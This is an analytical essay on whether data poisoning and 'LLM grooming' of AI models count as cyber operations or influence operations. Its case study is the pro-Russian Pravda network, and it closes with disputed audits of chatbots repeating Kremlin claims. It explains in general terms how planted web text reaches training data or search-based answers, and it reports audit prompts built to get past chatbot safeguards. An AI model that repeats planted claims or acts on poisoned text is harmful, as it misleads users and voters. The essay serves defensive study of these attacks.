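# Are information attacks on AI models cyber conflict, influence operations or a new kind of threat?

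## The dispute and the terms it depends on

In an AI-targeted information attack, someone publishes or plants information to change what an AI model says or does. The usual target is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT and write the answers that search engines now show above their links. If a model picks up a false story in training, or retrieves it while answering a question, it can repeat the story to people who have never visited the site where it began. "Attack" has its everyday meaning here and does not imply that any such act is an attack in law.

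Officials and researchers disagree about whether information attacks on AI models are cyber conflict, influence operations or a new kind of threat. The classification matters because cyber operations and influence operations tend to fall to different agencies, under different laws, and call for different responses. A security agency secures or repairs a system, while a foreign ministry exposes the publisher or imposes sanctions on it.

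One answer is that the problem belongs to cybersecurity. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats disinformation as a form of data poisoning, meaning the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or retrieves. It recommends security engineering measures, including cryptographic checks on files, digital signatures and records of where data came from. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* goes further and calls such poisoning "in essence, a cyberattack", with the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of news sites, as its example. The agencies' advice does not commit them to that view. They wrote for organisations that have to protect data, and a company may need to guard against false text whether or not the text's publisher carried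 out a cyber operation.

The European Union's diplomatic service classifies the same conduct as influence. EEAS (2026) lists "LLM grooming", the flooding of the public web with slanted text in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it, among the ways foreign states use AI to manipulate information, alongside cloned voices and fake accounts. On this view, the propagandist still wants people to believe something, and the model is a new intermediary. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an adversary, who treats future models "as a proxy to reach their users". But it also describes one who wants to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. The influence label fits this second adversary less well, because they are not trying to persuade anybody.

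Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), argues that data poisoning works differently from both cyber and influence operations. Cyber operations usually require access to a protected system, and influence operations usually require exposure to persuasive content. Poisoning exploits AI developers' routine practice of scraping public data and reusing each other's models, and the person affected may never see the original text. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, also wants a separate category, a "cognitive threat", but distinguishes grooming from classical data poisoning because poisoning corrupts datasets that a developer has curated, while grooming floods sources open to everyone. The security agencies do not make this distinction, and their guidance covers both curated datasets and raw web crawls.

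### Two routes into an answer

Before releasing a language model, a developer trains it on a large body of text, much of which automated programs called crawlers have copied from the public web. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights do not record which pages the model learned from or what it learned from each, so nobody can find a sentence in the trained model and delete it.

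A planted text has to survive several steps to enter a model's training data. Graf and colleagues looked at an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and posts text through the comment forms of other people's websites. Using a sample from a large web crawl and simulated comments, they estimated the probability that a page carries comments (3.4 per cent), that a planted comment survives the conversion of the page into plain text (71.9 per cent), and that the result passes the filters for language and quality (5.5 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 0.13 per cent, the share of pages an attacker tries that would end up in the training data with the planted text. Earlier research had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Getting that many into the training data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which is feasible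 with software that posts comments automatically. The estimate is generous to the attacker, since it assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment system.

Retrieval happens after release, when somebody asks a question. The system runs a web search and gives the model the question and the text of some of the results, and the model writes an answer from them. Its weights don't change. A single page can be enough to influence the answer if the topic is a data void, meaning that reliable sources have published little on it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro. Material from the planted page, or a link to it, appeared in 31 per cent of cases. The figure was 42.3 per cent excluding pages on new sites that were left for search engines to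 discover. These rates apply to users who already ask about the planted topic in the attacker's terms, and the experiment did not measure how many people would do so.

In both studies the attacker can do only what any member of the public can do on the web. The routes differ most in what happens once somebody notices. A search company can drop a bad page from its index, or an AI company can block the site, and later answers will no longer draw on it. This works less well against a persistent publisher. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, points out that new domains replace blocked ones and that other sites carry the same claims. In a May 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the stories, now from other Russian propaganda outlets. (Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product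 for this problem.)

A poisoned model has no page to remove, and Graf and colleagues warn that its developer may have to retrain it from scratch. The NSA guidance notes that adding clean text to outnumber the bad helps only during training. Researchers have worked on "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without a full retraining. However, *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely the field uses that term, cites tests in which existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour that poisoned samples had caused. These difficulties make prevention more attractive. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one model blacklisted known disinformation sites before training. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses alternative views on some subjects and so skews what a crawler finds.

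### What the labels mean

Cybersecurity specialists define their subject through three properties of data and systems. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, integrity means nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means authorised users can reach it when they need it. A cyber operation, in the narrow sense, is an action through computer networks that affects at least one of the three. Stealing a voter register breaches its confidentiality, changing the names in it breaches its integrity, and knocking the election office's website offline breaches the site's availability. Some lawyers use a much wider definition. The one in the legal toolkit of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, covers any use of cyber capabilities "to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace". Depending on what counts as a cyber capability, the word "through"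 could extend this definition to a good deal of online propaganda.

Whether poisoned data lacks integrity can depend on which official definition is used. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines data integrity as "the property that data has not been altered in an unauthorized manner". Suppose a propagandist puts a false article on their own website and a crawler copies it exactly. Nobody has altered the data without permission, so it has integrity under this definition. The US statutory wording that NIST reproduces elsewhere, "improper information modification or destruction", leaves slightly more room to call this a breach of integrity. The NSA guidance uses the US intelligence community's definition, under which integrity depends on how far the data's origin, history and conformity with an organisation's rules give grounds for trusting it. By that standard, the same copied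 article has poor integrity because of where it came from. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a case of LLM grooming and still disagree on whether it affected the integrity of anything.

An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort to change what people believe or how they act. The definition in INSS's *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus* adds a state-linked organisation that sustains the effort and a strategic aim of manipulating audiences in ways that erode a target state's security. In *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025) describe deliberate activities "to sway public opinion and manipulate decision-making", and note that there is little consensus on how to describe them. These definitions all seem to assume a human audience. It is unclear whether "decision-making" still applies when an AI agent makes the decision.

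The EU's term is foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. EEAS defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens values, procedures and political processes, and that state or non-state actors carry out in a manipulative, intentional and coordinated way. The definition is about conduct and does not require the content to be false or a human to read it, which is presumably why EEAS could add LLM grooming to its list without changing the definition. Intent still needs evidence, however, and EEAS writes only that Portal Kombat, another name for the Pravda network, is "suspected" of grooming.

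A hybrid threat is a coordinated mix of hostile military and non-military means that usually stays below the threshold of armed conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, counts information manipulation among the hallmarks of hybrid threats, and the EEAS describes Russian information campaigns in 2025 that accompanied drone incursions and sabotage. The term fits a campaign better than a single act. Calling a planted web page part of a hybrid threat places it in a larger plan but doesn't settle whether the page itself is a cyber operation, an influence operation or something else.

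The habit of sorting acts into technical and psychological ones is largely Western. Paikowsky and Matania (2019), both of whom had worked in Israel's cyber directorate, made the usual division, separating the penetration of computers belonging to election authorities, parties or the media from familiar influence operations that take advantage of the internet. Hanhijärvi does much the same by leaving cyber threats and electronic warfare out of "information manipulation". Russian doctrine puts the two together. Hanhijärvi describes its concept of "information confrontation" as a continuous conflict in which psychological operations, information technology, intelligence and electronic warfare all serve to weaken an adversary. A Russian planner would therefore have little reason to classify a poisoned chatbot as either technical or psychological. This doctrine does not necessarily mean close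 coordination, since Hanhijärvi also describes Russian agencies as rivals whose efforts overlap and sometimes conflict.

Western analysts have borrowed heavily from cybersecurity to study influence. A "kill chain" breaks an attack into the steps an attacker must complete, so that a defender can look for ways to interrupt each one. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues trace how Norway's defence research establishment adapted the cyber version to social media campaigns, and how other groups built catalogues of influence techniques modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods from the US research organisation MITRE. The best known is now DISARM, which sorts more than a hundred techniques, including flooding the information space, under sixteen tactics that range from planning a strategy to assessing the results. EEAS even records its incidents in STIX, a data format for exchanging intelligence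 about cyber threats, so an official report on propaganda can look much like a report on hacking. The shared vocabulary shows that similar methods can be used to analyse both, but it is poor evidence that hacking and propaganda are the same kind of act.

### Four questions and a false notice about polling stations

Since the labels overlap, it helps to put the same plain questions to each case before choosing one.

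1. Was access unauthorised? If somebody got into a system without permission, there is a strong case for calling the act a cyber operation.
2. What did the attacker alter, a system or only the public web?
3. Is the end target a person's belief or a machine's action? Influence operations work on people. An AI agent that cancels a booking because of a planted sentence has done something without anyone being persuaded.
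4. Who can repair the damage? This may be an election office, a website, a search company or the developer of a model, and they are rarely the same body.

In an invented example, someone wants to spread a false claim before an election that the polling stations in the eastern half of Harle, a small town, have closed for good and that voters there must travel to the next town. They could do this in at least four ways.

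| Method | Unauthorised access? | What changes? | End target | Who can repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Post the claim to readers on social media | No | The public web | A voter's belief | The platform, or the election office by denying it |
| (b) Publish it where AI search will find it | No | The public web | A voter's belief, or an AI assistant's action | The search or AI company |
| (c) Plant it in text that a model absorbs in training | Usually no | The public web, then the model's weights | A voter's belief, or an AI assistant's action | The model's developer |
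| (d) Break into a newspaper's database and insert it | Yes | The newspaper's system | A voter's belief | The newspaper |

The social media post is an influence operation if the effort is coordinated, and FIMI if a foreign state is behind it. Voters see the claim itself, and the election office can answer it where they saw it. The break-in is just as easy to classify. It is a cyber operation because an intruder altered stored data without permission, which violates integrity on any of the definitions above. Paikowsky and Matania's division also puts intrusions into media systems on the technical side. The intruder wants to mislead voters, but that doesn't change the classification, and neither does a chatbot quoting the altered article before the newspaper restores the original.

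The page written for AI search is harder to classify. Its author owns the site and is entitled to publish on it. The crawler copies the page correctly, the search engine returns it because little else exists about polling stations in eastern Harle, and the model summarises what it receives. Every component works as its makers intended, and the voter still gets a false answer. Under NIST's definition of integrity, nothing has happened to any data, but under the definition in the NSA guidance, the answer rests on data that nobody should have trusted. The influence label fits better, since a person reads the result and stays at home, but it is still awkward because the voter asked a neutral question and may never look at the page behind the answer. Guerra and colleagues found that the models attached a warning to only 26.8 per cent of the planted content they cited or used. An AI summary also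 hides the odd mix of sources that might put a reader of ordinary search results on guard. If the voter has an AI assistant that books a taxi to the polls, and the planted page leads it to send the taxi to the wrong town, the page has worked on a machine and the voter's beliefs hardly matter. The election office can help by publishing a clear notice where little other information exists, though it cannot make the search engine rank the notice first.

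Planting the claim in training data takes longer. The text has to be on the web well before the developer collects its data, so a rumour about election morning would come too late, while a claim that the polling stations have closed for good might last. This method does change a system, since the finished model's weights differ from what they would have been. But the developer's own training run changed them, using text that its crawler collected from public pages. Whether the attacker "altered" the model depends on how far back one traces the causes, and traditional definitions of intrusion are little help with that. The attacker also has little control over the outcome. If the developer's filters discard every copy, only comments and web pages that look like ordinary propaganda remain. Under a classification based on effects, whether the same conduct counted as a cyber operation would then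 depend on a filter that the attacker never saw.

This case is also the hardest to repair. The election office and the search company can correct the web, but that doesn't change the model. The developer could make the chatbot look up polling places instead of answering from its training, which would hide the false claim but leave it in the weights. Other companies may already have built products on the same model. The NSA guidance warns that bad data can compromise those products as well, and their owners may not know what was in the original training data.

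## The Pravda network and the claim that it writes for machines

The Pravda network's sites republish pro-Russian material in many languages, much of it about the war in Ukraine. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network has no connection with the Russian media outlets of the same name. Researchers who thought the network was writing for machines coined the term "LLM grooming" to describe the practice. The evidence for such an operation should therefore be at least as strong here as anywhere else.

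The network became widely known through *Portal Kombat*, a technical report published on 12 February 2024 by VIGINUM, the French state agency for detecting foreign interference online. VIGINUM found 193 sites and sorted them into three generations. The oldest, dating from 2013 onwards, were named after Russian and Ukrainian towns and mostly carried harmless news about sport, festivals and local institutions. From April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, 41 more appeared for Russian speakers in Ukraine, some covering places on or near the front line such as Kherson. Five sites with "pravda" in their names began publishing in the summer of 2023, for readers in France, the German-speaking countries, Poland, Spain, and Britain and the United States. The later two generations shared a page design, a browser icon and a range of Russian server addresses, which led VIGINUM to the older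 sites. VIGINUM thought the network's main aim was to present the war favourably and denigrate Ukraine and its leaders, and its report did not mention AI.

In a second instalment two days later, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a small web development company in Simferopol, in occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's logo appeared at the bottom of old archived copies of the sites, and an email address on still older copies belonged to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The sites also shared technical features with Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but VIGINUM could not confirm a direct link. It could only hypothesise that TigerWeb was a contractor for a client it had not identified.

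The EU went further when it sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb in July 2025. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025), member states held him responsible for supporting policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The reasons given for listing him, which do not mention AI, are that his company runs Portal Kombat and that its portals spread pro-Russian content in Western countries.

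The network kept growing after it was exposed. Fact-checkers working with the European Digital Media Observatory reported in *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) that it had expanded significantly within weeks. By early 2025 it had sites for countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, as well as for individual languages, NATO and Emmanuel Macron. The site for Syria opened shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

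The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US non-profit that studies disinformation, examined this expansion in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published on 26 February 2025. It counted 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains, and judged that they were most likely intended for the crawlers that feed search engines and the programs that collect text for training language models. ASP called the technique LLM grooming. It compared grooming with search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a site higher in search results, and said that malign intent was the difference. It also compared grooming with data poisoning, which it called a type of cyber attack, but considered grooming a more covert way into a dataset. ASP said only that the Pravda sites "may have been custom-built" for this purpose, and listed two other possible motives that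 could operate at the same time.

### From a Telegram post to a footnote

The network's articles are all republished material, which its software collects from Russian news agencies, official websites and public channels on Telegram, a messaging app popular in Russia and Ukraine. Among the 4.3 million articles it examined, the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) found that up to 75 per cent of the material came from Telegram. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has tracked the network with a Finnish company called CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* lists the state agencies TASS, with 136,000 mentions, and RIA Novosti, with 99,000, as the top news outlets. The only editorial work VIGINUM could find was the choice of sources for each country. The French site drew on French-language Telegram channels,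 one of which had 474 subscribers.

Software then translates the posts, often badly. A French article about Catherine Colonna, France's foreign minister at the time, called her "the Column". A Chinese-language article for readers in Taiwan wrote "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries, as software translating from Russian would.

The network duplicates articles across its sites. In early 2025 ASP found identical English articles on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and most of the non-English sites had recently added an English version, so one post can appear at dozens of addresses. The operators also make the pages easy to collect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the main English-language site uses two standard files, one that sets which pages crawlers may visit and one that lists the site's pages. A crawler that reads both can copy the whole site quickly.

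The last step depends on other people, and Wikipedia is the best-documented case. For DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), CheckFirst searched Wikipedia and found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages, in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so a claim that gets into an article can reach a model even if the developer has blocked every Pravda site.

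It is less clear that anyone planned this. Most of the links go to crimea-news.com and other sites from the oldest generation, and many support biographies or entries about regional politics. An editor looking for a source on a Crimean official could easily have cited one of these sites in good faith. VIGINUM found a more suspicious case, in which a user added two articles from the French Pravda site to a page on the Red Sea crisis the day after the page was created. But a single case is weak evidence of a campaign, and DFRLab did not show that the network's operators placed the links it counted.

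Journalists and bloggers link to the network too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, found that 919 outside websites had linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025. For ISD's *Link by link* (2025), analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. They judged that 81 per cent treated the Pravda article as a credible source, and only 3 per cent explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the outlets that had used the network as an ordinary source. Even a critical link can help the network, because search engines tend to treat links as a sign that a page is worth showing.

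### How much it publishes

The most quoted estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. ASP picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours, in January and early February 2025. The average was 213 per site, which comes to about 20,000 articles every two days across all 97 sites, or more than 3.6 million a year.

Ten sites is a small sample when the sites differ so much. The one for Guinea-Bissau published three articles in its 48 hours, and the Serbian-language one published 1,112, more than half of the sample's total. Without the Serbian site, the same method gives about two million articles a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. For this reason, ASP thought its estimate was too low. The estimate is probably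 the right order of magnitude, but no more precise than that.

The figure has since been reported as a total for 2024. NewsGuard's researchers, quoted in Seed Daily, wrote of "3,600,000 articles in 2024", and *TildeOpen LLM* repeats this as the number published "in 2024 alone". The number seems to be ASP's estimate, but ASP projected it from a few weeks in 2025, after the network had grown, so it makes little sense to apply it to the year before.

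DFRLab and CheckFirst avoid the sampling problem by counting the articles on every Pravda site that CheckFirst has detected. An early total from their public dashboard was 3.7 million articles over the network's whole life, and by November 2025 ISD put the total at more than 5.8 million. These counts leave out undetected sites. They also count the same story again each time it appears on another site, so the number of distinct stories must be far smaller.

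ISD's figure of up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025 is a peak, so it is not comparable with ASP's average of about 10,000 a day. A year at that peak rate would produce 8.4 million articles, well above ISD's own total for everything the network had published by November 2025. Output varies widely. Maldita.es' *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025) records more than 150,000 posts in six months on the sites for Spain and its regional languages. Their busiest day was 28 April 2025, when Spain had a nationwide blackout.

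### The case for a machine audience

ASP's main argument starts from how few people seem to read the sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. At the rate ASP recorded in January, the site was publishing more than fifty articles for every visit. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's homepages had eight subscribers or fewer. The twelve X accounts still working had 18 to 57 followers each and all followed one another.

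The sites are also unpleasant to use. ASP found no search function, overlapping photos and videos, and homepages that sometimes would not scroll. It contrasted them with the well-organized, searchable website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. ASP reasoned that Russian propagandists can build a good website and will pay for an audience when they want one, so a network that makes no such effort is probably meant for readers other than people.

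This is suggestive, but a website with few readers may simply have failed to attract them. X had suspended or disabled 29 of the network's accounts, which explains much of why the remaining ones were so small. Readership was also not always so low. VIGINUM reported an average of 31,000 visits to each of the five original Pravda sites in November 2023, with 55,000 for the Spanish one. The ISD study is evidence that people do come across the articles, since hundreds of writers linked to them.

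Mass duplication is a better argument that the network's articles are meant for machines. People in Pyongyang or Damascus seem to have little reason to need the same English article on two different sites, but a program that collects web pages might well take both copies. ASP also found a site for the Basque language that published nothing specific to Basque communities. However, developers often remove repeated text before training, and ASP acknowledged that it did not know whether they would catch these copies. It also allowed that the operators of some of the odder sites might want to spread news about those countries to human readers in the rest of the world.

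ASP's argument from timing is weak. It dated the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that the builders had language models in mind. The date is roughly right for the sites with "pravda" in their names. But VIGINUM found that the same company ran automated news portals from 2013 and launched sites with nearly the same design from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The 2023 sites extended this earlier approach to countries that were supporting Ukraine.

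The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who spreads pro-Kremlin propaganda. According to The Decoder, he told a conference there that the more diverse the information put out, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". So at least one pro-Kremlin propagandist had thought of the technique and recommended it in public. But the evidence on TigerWeb doesn't show that Dougan runs the Pravda network or speaks for it, and his remark can't establish what Shevchenko or his client wanted.

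DFRLab nevertheless wrote in April 2026 that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. It added mainly technical evidence, namely the crawler-friendly files and a rapid rise in the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. But the same investigation also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge's article pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive had saved only empty pages. DFRLab concluded that success in reaching AI models often depends on chance. A network could therefore also reach them by accident, so the ease with which crawlers read Pravda's pages is weak evidence of why its operators built them that way.

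### Other reasons to run such a network

The aim of ranking well in search results explains much of the same evidence. TigerWeb sells search engine optimisation and has boasted of lifting sites to the top of Google and Yandex. VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site did not appear among the first results for a broad search such as "France Ukraine", but came top for a narrow one about a Palestinian trade union leader in October 2023. Publishing in bulk, especially on a day like that of the Spanish blackout, is a sensible way to exploit data voids. Any search specialist would also set up the files that help Common Crawl copy the site.

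Sanctions give the operators another motive. The EU, the United States and Canada have restricted or sanctioned many of the outlets that the network copies. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) describes the reposting and translation as an attempt to get round sanctions and reach a wider audience. That would require many domains and cheap translation, so the network would look much the same even if language models did not exist. The timing of its growth also fits a human audience. DFRLab's data show new sites appearing in April 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. That was too late for their content to enter a model's training data before the vote, although a chatbot with web search could have found it.

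There may also be a commercial reason. If TigerWeb is a contractor, as VIGINUM suspects, and its client judges it by the number of articles, it has a strong incentive to publish as many as possible and little reason to fix the scrolling. This would explain the neglected sites at least as well as grooming does. But this is a guess, because VIGINUM did not identify a client or any contract terms.

The operators could also be trying to alarm Western observers, who have given a cheaply made network a lot of attention. That can't be why the network began, because it ran for about a decade before VIGINUM exposed it, but the attention might have encouraged the operators to continue. This theory is hard to test, because almost anything the network does that makes the news would seem to confirm it.

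These motives can coexist, and search ranking and grooming have become hard to tell apart. A company that has spent ten years pushing pro-Russian pages up the search results will also reach chatbots that search the web, without changing its methods or even its intentions. There is good evidence that the operators want automated systems to find their pages, much weaker evidence that they are targeting language models in particular, and weaker evidence still that they are targeting training data. An internal instruction or a former employee's account could settle this. For now, the EEAS wording of March 2026, that the network is "suspected" of grooming, fits the evidence better than DFRLab's "almost certainly".

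### Access, alteration, target and repair

The Pravda network's activity is not a cyber operation if the test is unauthorised access. Nobody alleges that its operators broke into any system. They publish on domains they control and copy from public sites, and Wikipedia lets almost anyone add a link.

The Pravda network has certainly altered the public web, but it is harder to say whether it has altered any AI system. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, but each monthly release of the archive contains about two billion pages, and being in the archive doesn't guarantee a place in anyone's training data. DFRLab tested whether particular articles had entered the training data of a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, by giving it the opening of each article and checking whether it continued word for word. The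 model reproduced an RT story about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost exactly, but nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab could not use the model to test Pravda's own articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023.

Even if ASP is right that the network writes for machines, its ultimate aim is to influence what people believe. The articles praise Russia's war and attack Ukraine's government, which matters to the operators only if the message eventually reaches people. The evidence doesn't suggest that they want to make an AI system malfunction or carry out some action.

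Repairing the damage falls to search companies and AI developers, who can block the Pravda network's domains, and to Wikipedia's editors and the owners of the 919 linking sites, who can remove their links. None of them can stop the network from publishing, and sanctions have not stopped it either. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), more than twenty of the network's sites ran an unsupported story in February 2026 that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister of a "catastrophic" situation at the front.

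All of this fits the definition of an influence operation, and the EU's definition of FIMI, whether or not it targets AI models. Calling it something more would require evidence that the operators intended to change the output of AI models, or that they have changed it. The evidence of intent is circumstantial, and the evidence of effect is disputed. Some audits have found leading chatbots repeating the network's claims up to a third of the time, while ISD found that popular models rarely cite its sites.

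## Disputed audits of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims

Researchers audit chatbots for pro-Kremlin claims by asking several models a set of questions and classifying the answers. Four audits published between March 2025 and December 2026 gave headline rates of 33 per cent, 5 per cent, about 70 per cent and under 10 per cent. The first two date from the spring of 2025 and tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced. The other two tested newer models, and their rates are even further apart.

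### A third or a twentieth

The 33 per cent comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (6 March 2025). NewsGuard counted 207 provably false claims spread by the Pravda network. Its analysts tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity, on 15 of these claims, using three types of prompt for each. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim. A "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for details. A "malign actor" prompt tried to make the chatbot write misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting round its safeguards.

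Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Fifty-six answers linked directly to Pravda articles. When the analysts asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated Kremlin claims 5 per cent of the time. On 22 April 2025 the team, from the universities of Manchester and Bern, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from the NewsGuard report. Three covered familiar propaganda themes that reputable media had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five used details found only in pro-Kremlin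 sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Four instances of each chatbot answered every question in Manchester and four more in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

Only 21 of these answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8 per cent, and four of those used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports".

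The averages hide large differences between products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, more than a quarter of all its answers, but rarely backed the claims. Which product looks worst therefore depends on whether an audit counts false answers or links.

Both audits also used very few questions. Asking each of 13 questions 32 times shows how stable the answers are, but gives little indication of how the chatbots would answer other questions. NewsGuard's 450 answers have the same weakness because they concern only 15 claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

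### The complaints about NewsGuard's method

Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its audit's full set of prompts or coding scheme, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had not distinguished false claims that chatbots repeated from those they flagged as disinformation.

The criticism about prompts is the most serious. NewsGuard described its prompt styles and scoring rules but quoted only a few of the prompts and withheld the results for individual chatbots. It also did not break down the results by prompt style, although a third of the prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation. Those prompts accounted for 150 answers, and the published percentages imply 151 false answers across all prompts. NewsGuard's examples include ten failures on more ordinary questions, six about Truth Social and four about a staged video of Ukrainian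 soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. The failure rate on ordinary questions could therefore be anywhere from about 3 per cent to about 50 per cent. The difference matters because a user who deliberately gets propaganda from a chatbot has not been misled.

The criticism about flagged claims is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it refuted the claim, even when the chatbot listed Pravda articles among its sources. But it counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Some readers would take such a caveat seriously, but others would stop reading before they reached it. In a later test, Meta's chatbot repeated an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and expressed no doubt about it until the sixth paragraph.

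NewsGuard had addressed part of the dispute before Alyukov's team published. Sadeghi, one of the two researchers behind the audit, wrote in June 2025 that chatbots tend to do well on events the mainstream press has covered heavily. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek had correctly called it a Russian atrocity. She also defended NewsGuard's personas as reflecting real use, such as a voter looking for information or a worried parent. This is a reasonable defence of the innocent and leading prompts, but not of the malign ones.

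ASP's chief executive, Nina Jankowicz, shared the alarm. Chopra (2025), in *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, a report for the news agency AFP, quoted her as calling the network's ability to spread disinformation on such a scale "unprecedented". Her comments were about the network's potential to influence AI systems and did not address NewsGuard's counting method.

NewsGuard has since separated out the prompts that imitate ordinary users in at least some of its work. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, reported that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15 per cent of the time on such prompts. That is less than half the 2025 headline figure, although it covers one chatbot and a later set of claims. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product that it launched alongside the March 2025 audit. This commercial interest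 is a good reason to want the full list of prompts, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's count wrong.

The timing of the two 2025 tests also makes their results hard to compare. When Alyukov's team reused five of NewsGuard's questions in late April, NewsGuard's report had been public for almost seven weeks, and AFP had told its subscribers worldwide that the Truth Social story was false. A chatbot searching the web could by then find corrections that may not have existed when NewsGuard ran its test. NewsGuard's own publicity could therefore explain some of the fall from 33 per cent to 5 per cent.

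### The 2026 results

The highest of the four rates comes from researchers who sought out the hardest questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026, the British non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) built its questions from data voids on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French company's model, each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of these answers and Mistral in 71 per cent.

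However, a chatbot can repeat a claim without endorsing it. In one question, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported that it had, but GDI says this did not happen. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times and changed its answer each time. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence that the village had fallen to stating as fact that Russia had taken it.

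Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral, which are better figures to compare with the other audits. They are still high, but some of the claims were contested rather than proven false.

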